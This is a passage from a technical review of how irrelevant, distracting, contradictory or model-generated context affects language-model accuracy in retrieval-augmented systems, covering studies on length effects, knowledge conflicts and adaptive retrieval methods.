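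Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens added, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on school mathematics.

In the strictest test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it, but kept the position numbers that the evidence and the question would have had with the filler in between. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. Since the model could attend to the same text as in the short version, they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

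Liu disputes that masking isolates the effect of length. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which never occurs in training, so the gap itself could cause the errors. Liu reproduced the drop on multiple-choice questions with two other models, then applied masking to the secret-code task. At 32,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 96–99% when neutral filler was visible and 48–54% when the same filler was masked.

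Liu also compared four kinds of padding on the multiple-choice questions, using the same model and 4,096 tokens.

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace did far more harm than ordinary neutral text of the same length, so it's also a poor way to test the effect of length. The harm appeared at 4,096 tokens but not at 2,048. Thousands of consecutive spaces are probably almost as unusual in training data as a gap in the positions.

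This settles the question for finding a fact in up to 32,000 tokens, at least for one small model, but not for reasoning. Liu reports no results for multiple-choice questions with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, where Du and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy.

Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of filler essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. The improvement suggests that the surrounding text hurts reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the essays' length or their content caused the loss.

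### What makes a passage distracting

Real search results rarely contain sentences identical to the evidence except for one number. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much ordinary irrelevant passages mislead a reader. They gave the model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain one. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

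$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A model that ignores the instruction and answers from knowledge stored in its parameters also gets a high score, even if the passage didn't mislead it. The researchers therefore mainly use the score to compare passages for the same question.

Some passages came from searches. For others, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor:

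- **Related topic:** the passage covers a nearby subject. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives the birth date of his son.
- **Hypothetical:** the passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth anniversary, it describes a hunting trip that couples took in ancient Rome.
- **Negation:** the passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
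- **Modal statement:** the passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for example that builders "may have" used a certain kind of ramp for the pyramids.

Passages from ordinary searches were among the most distracting, and modal statements were the most distracting of the generated types. Passages on a related topic were the least distracting, probably because they contain nothing that could be mistaken for an answer. The same passages tended to mislead the seven models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

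Distractors also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was in the input. A passage counted as a hard distractor if its score was above 0.8 and as a weak one if it was below 0.2. Adding one hard distractor to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, so size gave little protection. A weak distractor lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1 point.

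In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, while a distracting passage called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

Stronger retrievers can return irrelevant passages that do more harm. A passage without the answer ranks highly only if it closely resembles one that has it, and that resemblance can mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting, because it kept only the most convincing ones.

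Stronger search can still improve accuracy. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor among the top ten results for over 60% of questions with dense retrieval. But Qwen2.5 7B answered 68.0% of questions correctly with the top five passages from dense retrieval, compared with 51.2% with keyword search. Dense retrieval found the correct passage more often, which more than made up for its harder distractors. Adding a reranker to it raised accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

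Training can make a model less likely to be distracted by irrelevant passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with hard distractors. Its accuracy on TriviaQA questions with no relevant passages rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, compared with 56.8% after training on ordinary search results. The model evidently already knew many of these answers, but the passages had kept it from giving them. On questions with a relevant passage, training on hard distractors was slightly less effective than training on ordinary results.

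### Where the evidence sits

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information at the start or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". The effect was large in small models of that period. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the correct passage and 18 distractors. It answered 38% of questions correctly when the correct passage was next to the question, 23% when it was farthest from the question, and 18% when it was in the middle.

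By 2025, differences between positions were much smaller in the same kind of test. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors. Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.7% when the passage came last, 80.8% when it came first, and 79.0–79.9% in between. Distractors also did more harm in the positions where relevant passages helped more. Hard distractors had a distracting effect of 36–44% at the start or end of the input and 28–34% in the middle.

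Developers have tried to exploit the position effect by placing the top-ranked passages where the model uses them best, but this hardly helped with real search results. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% with five ways of ordering the top five passages, and none differed significantly from a random order. The researchers attribute this to the top results including both the best passages and the worst distractors, so a favourable position increases the influence of both.

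Order matters more when the passages come from one document. In the study by Laitenberger and colleagues, restoring their original order helped GPT-4o answer questions about very long documents, probably because a story or an argument is easier to follow in sequence.

### The claim that random documents help

In the 2024 study *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small models the passage containing the answer, then added other passages. Adding one distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, but adding randomly chosen Wikipedia passages sometimes raised accuracy. With 14 random passages before the correct one, Llama 2 reached 58.6%. Four random passages raised the accuracy of MPT, another model with 7 billion parameters, from 21.5% to 29.3%.

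Adding random passages to ordinary search results also helped, by up to 35% in relative terms. Even strings of random words helped. The researchers suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the input with random ones. They speculated that the extra text prevented a known failure in which a model's attention narrows too much and its output degenerates.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then changed the setup. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. It did not use the chat format that some of the models were trained on, and responses were cut off after 15 tokens. The revised setup used that format, allowed responses of up to 100 tokens, and dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" instruction.

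The table shows accuracy with the correct passage alone and with 14 random passages in front of it.

| Model | Original setup, alone | Original setup, with random passages | Revised setup, alone | Revised setup, with random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
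| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Llama 3's large gain from random passages in the original setup came from a formatting failure. With only the correct passage in the input, 73.6% of its outputs contained blanks to fill in, such as a row of underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens". Adding random passages happened to make these blanks less common. Once the researchers fixed the setup, accuracy without random passages rose sharply, and adding them lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

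The result still depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. With a second revised prompt, Qwen2.5 gained about 2 points from random passages, but the other four models gained nothing or lost accuracy. The reproduction agrees with the other evidence that unrelated passages do little harm when the correct one is present, but it gives no reason to add random text on purpose.

### Tests on newer and larger models

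Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by shortening inputs instead of lengthening them. One set of tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about people, rooms and objects in passages from old books. Arjmandi cut each input to a quarter of its length in two ways. One removed the middle, and the other removed only book text and kept every fact.

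| Model | Full input | Quarter kept, middle removed | Quarter kept, all facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5–33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7–72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1–93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the middle of the input hurt every model because it almost always deleted a necessary fact. An experiment that shortens inputs this way can make long inputs look useful when the shortened ones are just missing evidence.

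Removing only the book text, which is unrelated to the questions, raised accuracy by 8 points for Haiku and 10 for Sonnet. So unrelated text can hurt a model when the task is hard for it, unlike in Liu's simple test. The two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, gained almost nothing. Arjmandi attributes this to their already scoring near the maximum. That is true of GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so its remaining errors must have had some other cause.

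In another test, the models had to follow connections through a large network, given as a list. Removing the irrelevant connections, which were in the same format as the relevant ones, made no significant difference for any of the four models. This again suggests that a shared format does little harm by itself.

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about real documents, such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. Each question could be answered from one document, and they added two or four more, either on the same topic as the source or taken from other questions. The two kinds of added documents were similar in length. Inputs with four added documents were typically more than 360,000 characters long, or roughly 90,000 tokens.

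| Model | Source alone | Two on-topic | Two off-topic | Four on-topic | Four off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

On-topic documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than off-topic ones, a statistically significant difference when the two sizes were combined. Grok 4.3 lost accuracy mainly with four added documents, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no clear pattern. Differences of a few points are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once and the on-topic inputs were slightly longer. These documents were mild distractors, since the researchers removed any that might contain the answer and didn't select the rest for being misleading.

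*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models reasoned longer and became less accurate as distractors more closely resembled the question. Making the distractors longer didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to have come from the misleading content rather than the amount of text.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, put a whole collection of documents into the input and asked the model to identify the one that answered a question. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). Much of the drop occurred because many of the added documents closely matched the questions, which made the search harder. The accuracy of a conventional dense retriever, which has no long input to handle, fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%.

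The researchers also trained their own 0.6-billion-parameter model for the task. At one of its late layers, the correct document's contribution to the attention output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, but almost all of it now came from the wrong documents.

They then let only the 256 documents that a middle layer scored highest take part in attention at later layers. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%. Unlike Liu's correlations, this intervention shows that reducing the number of competing documents can restore accuracy. However, the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so it may have been unusually bad at handling 10,000, and a model trained on longer inputs might gain less.

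## What happens when the added text contradicts the model's memory?

Researchers call a disagreement between added text and a model's parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict. A model can follow a false passage even when its memory is correct. In May 2024, for example, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, an answer that *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces to a joke in a forum thread. A model can also rely on an outdated memory when the passage is correct. One trained before the 2026 men's football World Cup may name Argentina as champions even when its input includes a report of Spain's win.

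Following false passages raises the break rate, and keeping outdated memories lowers the repair rate. Making a reader follow its passages more closely increases the first error and reduces the second, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often the passages are right.

### Creating a conflict and scoring it

The simplest test puts a false statement before a question. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told each model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They let the model write up to ten tokens and checked whether the text contained "Warsaw" or "London". They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names, and the two methods mostly gave the same results.

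A model that answers "London" hasn't necessarily overridden its memory, because it may never have learned "Warsaw". The small models in the study almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't name the authors without the false statement either.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore first tested what each model had memorised. They kept a fact only if the model gave the same answer to several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly.

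Scoring is harder when answers are free text, because the grader is often a language model with its own memory. On 50 examples, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong for repeating a false passage, even when the task was to report what the passage said. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen judge model overstates the effect of a conflict (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, 2026). When they used a judge that agreed well with people, texts that models wrote from false data scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than texts written from true data.

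### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on capitals and five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time. They tested four things that might change this share:

- **Size.** Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53). Part of this is simply that larger models have memorised more facts.
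- **Post-training.** This is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It lowered the share by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral-3 family, it raised the share by 21 points for the versions trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5 for the reasoning versions.
- **How common the topic is.** In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital won more often for countries whose names are common in general text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such pattern.
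- **The wording of the question.** Starting the answer with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of asking a plain question changed the share by 95 points in Qwen3-14B. The paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 80 points, but either figure is far larger than the average effect of post-training.

Other text in the input also affects how often a model follows a false statement. All 31 models followed a false claim more often when a fluent passage elaborated it than when it was stated alone, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated text had no consistent effect. A paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in other model families. One prompt is therefore not enough to measure how strongly a model favours its memory in general.

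The kind of fact may matter more than its popularity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the added text on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for retrieval because models most need new text for facts that change.

### The role of instructions

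Explicitly telling a model which source to use has a larger effect than most of these factors. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on PopQA questions with one false sentence added, such as a wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. For the middle column, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the prompt then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. For the last column, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

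| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the 98% for GPT-5.5. In a variant that quoted the model's earlier answer back to it in the same message, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly without the document.

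These rates probably overstate how often the models would adopt a false claim from a real article, because a bare statement followed by a question can look like a premise the user wants the model to accept. But the last column shows that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could ignore the statement when instructed to.

Sun and colleagues found that such instructions can fail whether they tell the model to rely on the passage or on its memory. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on passages that absurdly contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it. When told to use only its own knowledge, it gave its memorised answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

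The last result looks much worse than GPT-5.5's 6%, but the two tests differ in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and their plausible contradictions came from datasets in which real sources disagree, so the contradicting answer was often defensible. Conflict mattered little when the model only had to copy a sentence out of the passage, though memory can still interfere with finding an answer in a text. In *MemoReason* (2026), researchers changed the answers in documents, and all nine models did worse on questions that required finding them. The drop was significant for six.

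Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text, which should reduce invented answers. The system in *In RAG We Trust?*, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, had this instruction and declined every question when the passages were off-topic. With ordinary retrieved passages, it also declined some questions it had answered correctly closed-book. For example, it named Colin Kaepernick's team, the San Francisco 49ers, closed-book but declined to when the search did not find the answer. Its accuracy was 77.6% with ordinary passages and 83.7% closed-book, though the closed-book prompt was necessarily different.

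The same instruction left the model vulnerable to false passages. The study altered the retrieved text by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting "not", and then counted the passages that had actually changed. "Right answers lost" is the share of answers that were right with the original passages and stopped being right after the change.

| Passages altered, out of three | Right answers lost | Answers containing an altered fact | Answers that declined to commit |
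|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Many of the lost answers were refusals, since the model lost right answers much more often than it repeated altered facts. It repeated 15% of the swapped names and numbers but only 1% of the inserted negations. The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, and the true value of the 72% figure could plausibly be from 52% to 92%.

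### Generated passages against retrieved ones

Some systems put a generated document and a retrieved one in the same input, and the two can contradict each other. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, noticed that adding a generated passage sometimes turned a right answer wrong, and built a direct contest to find out why. They started with about 32,500 questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

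1. They retrieved the top Wikipedia passage for each question and had a model write a background passage, as in GenRead. They limited the generated passage to about the same length.
2. The reader answered the question twice, once from each passage alone. The researchers kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, so that they could trace it.
3. They kept the questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right.
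4. The reader then answered with both passages in its input, in random order.

In the main test, the same model wrote the passages and read them. The table shows the percentage of right answers, split by which passage had led to the right answer on its own.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated right | Natural Questions, retrieved right | TriviaQA, generated right | TriviaQA, retrieved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
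| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

The test was built so that every reader would score 100% in each column if given only the right passage. When the retrieved passage was the right one, adding a wrong generated passage lowered the readers' scores by about 80 percentage points.

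The preference for generated text was partly justified, because the generated passage was right more often. It was right in 1,120 of GPT-4's 1,883 conflicts on Natural Questions, or 59%. GPT-4's own choices work out to about 61% right, barely better than always choosing the generated passage, so GPT-4's main failure was that it couldn't tell which passage was right.

### Explanations for the preference

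Tan and colleagues measured the preference by comparing the share of answers that matched the generated passage's answer, $\rho_{\text{gen}}$, with the share that matched the retrieved passage's answer, $\rho_{\text{ret}}$:

$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

The score is 1 for a model that always answers from the generated passage and −1 for one that always answers from the retrieved passage. On questions from Natural Questions where only the retrieved passage was right, the ideal score is −1, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 and Llama 2 13B scored 0.60.

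Models may prefer generated passages because these tend to repeat what the model has memorised. To test this, the researchers kept only questions where the model's closed-book answer, given without any passage, differed from both passages' answers. GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time, and its closed-book answer less than 1% of the time. Models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

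Similarity to the question may explain part of the preference for generated passages. On TriviaQA, these passages shared about twice as many words with the question as retrieved ones did (an overlap of 0.37 against 0.18), even though they were wrong. The preference grew with the gap in similarity. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers couldn't get models to write dissimilar passages that still answered the question.

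The researchers tested whether models prefer generated passages because they are whole, while retrieved passages are cut from longer articles. They had models write longer passages, cut them to the same length as the retrieved ones, and matched the versions for similarity. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B's preference score was 0.61 with whole generated passages, 0.26 with passages cut at the end of a sentence, and 0.22 with passages cut anywhere. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.48 on Natural Questions but only from 0.64 to 0.57 on TriviaQA. Completeness therefore accounts for some of the preference, but a clear preference remained.

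### Later tests

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The models paraphrased human-written passages, and some of the paraphrases had a false answer swapped in. Given a true human passage and their own false paraphrase, the models used the true one 67–81% of the time. But when GPT-3.5 wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, it chose them over human passages 75–86% of the time, even though both gave the right answer. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference. The two studies' results would be consistent if models prefer text written specifically to answer the question, whoever wrote it.

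In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When only the retrieved passage was right, the models answered 14–19% of questions correctly, about the same as the models in 2024. The researchers then trained a small model to rewrite retrieved text in the style of a generated passage, which raised accuracy to 66–77%.

That gain can't all come from style, because the rewriting model also receives the question and was trained on rewrites that had led a reader to the right answer. It therefore does some of the reader's work of finding the answer. Rewriting adds little time, raising the total per question from 0.16 to 0.18 seconds. It also adds errors: 9.2% of the facts in the rewritten text had no support in the original passages, compared with 33.7% for freely generated documents.

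Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, found no general preference for model-written text when passages don't conflict. They gave four newer reader models the same retrieved documents in fourteen forms, including model-written summaries and paraphrases, and accuracy depended mainly on whether a version still contained the answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), models credited their answers more often to documents labelled as human-written, including some that a model had written.

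### Can a model judge which source is right?

A model that picks a true passage over a false one is often just using its memory. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one of each, it used the true one 59–60% of the time on questions it had failed in all five attempts without added text, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that small advantage may come from how the researchers made the false passages, since replacing the answer in a passage can make it clash with the surrounding text.

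Models also use the reputation of a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models resolved conflicts between passages by a consistent ranking of source credibility. Repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could overturn the ranking. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79%.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy once a passage has been added to the input. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), misleading passages led three small models to repeatedly give the same wrong answer. A system that treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign of accuracy would accept those answers.

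Researchers can also find signals inside a model that predict whether it will follow its context or its memory, and editing those signals can change its answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that an unedited model relies on the same signals. Predicting which source a model will follow also doesn't establish which source is right.

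### Methods that weigh the two sources

One family of methods changes how the model picks each token. Context-aware decoding computes the probability of every possible next token $w$ with and without the passage $c$, and then exaggerates the difference that the passage makes:

$$\text{score}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\log p(w \mid c, q) - \alpha\,\log p(w \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours the passage. A variant called AdaCAD sets $\alpha$ separately at each step based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ, using a larger $\alpha$ when the difference is larger.

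Pham Van and Tran tested these and eleven other methods on questions about facts from Wikidata. For each question, they changed only the facts in the input, which could be right, wrong, a mixture of the two, or missing the fact needed to answer. They scored a right answer 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and reported the average times 100.

If a share $\pi$ of the inputs are right and the rest are wrong, a method that ignores $\pi$ has an expected score of

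$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

A reader's average score on a mix of right and wrong inputs rises linearly with the share that are right. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B reader scored 55.7 on right inputs and −19.1 on wrong ones, so it beats refusing every question, which scores 0, only when more than about a quarter of the inputs are right. AdaCAD scored 66.8 on right inputs, the best of any method, but was among the worst on wrong ones.

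AdaCAD fails there because disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. With wrong inputs, its average $\alpha$ was nearly the same whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The last column below covers 267 cases in which the closed-book answer was right and the input was wrong.

| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B | Overall score | Wrong answers when memory was right and the input wrong |
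|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 27.5 | 19.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 16.3 | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 15.0 | 69.7% |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 35.0 | 16.5% |

The ordinary reader and both decoding methods gave the right answer in only 11–13% of those cases, and mostly differed in how often they refused. Pham Van and Tran's method got 32.2% right. It has four steps:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the input. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it guesses.
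2. A small trained model estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The reader receives the question, the input and the notes with their confidence levels. It reports what the input says, what the model knows and how the two relate.
4. A second small model estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The system gives the best one if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines.

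The user also states how often the inputs are right, and the system adjusts the probability $P$ of any answer taken from the input:

$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0, \qquad \text{logit}\,x = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The second small model trained on data in which a quarter of the inputs were fully right, so $\pi_0 = 0.25$. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to an answer taken from the input, which is too low for the system to use that answer. If the user states that 75% of inputs are right, the odds rise ninefold, the probability becomes 0.86, and the system gives the answer.

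With Qwen3.5-35B, the method scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. It took 5 to 6 seconds per question, within the range of other methods that call a model several times. These figures come from the data the researchers used to develop the method. In the tests that varied the share of correct inputs, they also gave the method the true share. A company would have to estimate it, for instance by checking a sample of its retrieved passages by hand.

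The results were weaker on outside tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the Llama version beat two earlier methods by 12 and 26 points but still scored −29.1, so it gave far more wrong answers than right ones. GenRead, which ignores the document, scored higher, at −9.5, mostly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. Weighing memory against the text helps only when the memory is reliable enough. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reader.

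## Can a system decide when to add context?

A system can often tell which questions a model will answer correctly without help, and so skip searches that would waste time or turn a right answer wrong. Systems are much worse at deciding how many passages to read and when to stop searching. Researchers call methods for making these decisions adaptive retrieval. These methods try to keep unneeded passages out of the input, unlike those that weigh a passage against the model's memory after it arrives.

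### The decisions and the signals

An adaptive system decides whether to search at all, how much of the retrieved text to pass to the reader, and whether to search again. It can base these decisions on several signals:

- **Popularity:** skip the search when the subject is famous, since models know more about famous subjects, as Mallen and colleagues found.
- **Uncertainty:** search when the model gives its own answer a low probability, or gives different answers when asked several times.
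- **Predicted complexity:** have a small classifier read the question and estimate how many searches it needs.
- **Trained decisions:** train the model itself to write a search request when it needs one.

Popularity is the cheapest signal, but most research has used uncertainty.

### A threshold on confidence

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, use one of the simplest uncertainty rules:

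1. The model answers the question closed-book.
2. The system averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the $n$ tokens of its answer $a$:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

3. If $s(q)$ is at or above a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it searches, and the model answers again with the passages in its input.

Suppose a system searches only when the average log probability of the answer's tokens is below −0.2. A model answers "Anne Boleyn" when asked for Henry VIII's second wife, with invented token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. The average is −0.02, so the system doesn't search. The model then answers "Charlie Christian" when asked who wrote "Going to Kansas City", with invented probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The average is −0.86, so the system searches. The system also wouldn't search if the model gave a wrong answer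 with high probability.

Developers choose the threshold by trying several on questions with known answers. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because only how it ranks the questions matters. When Dong and colleagues rescaled the scores into realistic probabilities and chose the threshold again, every decision they checked stayed the same.

### Earlier methods

A long answer may need facts that the question doesn't mention, so one decision at the start isn't enough. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which decides sentence by sentence. The model drafts the next sentence without new passages, and the draft stays if every token has a probability of at least $\theta$. Otherwise, the system uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its input. The researchers set $\theta$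 to 0.8 for questions that combine two facts and to 0.4 for yes-or-no questions about common sense.

A wrong fact in the draft can mislead the search, as it can in any generated query. FLARE therefore drops tokens with a probability below 0.4 from the query, or has a model write a question that those tokens would answer. For example, if the draft names the university Joe Biden attended and those tokens have a low probability, the question might be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

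On 500 two-fact questions, GPT-3.5 got 28.2% exactly right without retrieval, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Most of FLARE's gain over the single search came from using the drafted next sentence as the query. Searching before every sentence gave 48.8% with that query, but only 39.0% with the previous sentence. Choosing when to search mattered more on the common-sense questions, where accuracy dropped once the system searched for more than half of the sentences.

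Later methods decide when to search in other ways. *Self-RAG* (2023) trains the reader to write special markers that request a search and indicate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the text. *DRAGIN* (2024) also uses token probabilities but builds its queries from the model's attention scores, which some commercial services don't reveal. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) uses a classifier to choose between no search, one search and repeated searches.

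### Simple estimates against purpose-built methods

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods built to decide when to search with 27 general ways of estimating uncertainty. All used Llama 3.1 8B and keyword search over Wikipedia. The table averages their results over three sets of single-fact questions and three sets that require combining facts, with 500 questions per set. "Entropy threshold", one of the simple estimates, triggers a search when the probabilities for at least one token in the closed-book answer are too spread out.

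| Method | Accuracy, single fact | Accuracy, several facts | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entropy threshold | 48.9% | 29.7% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

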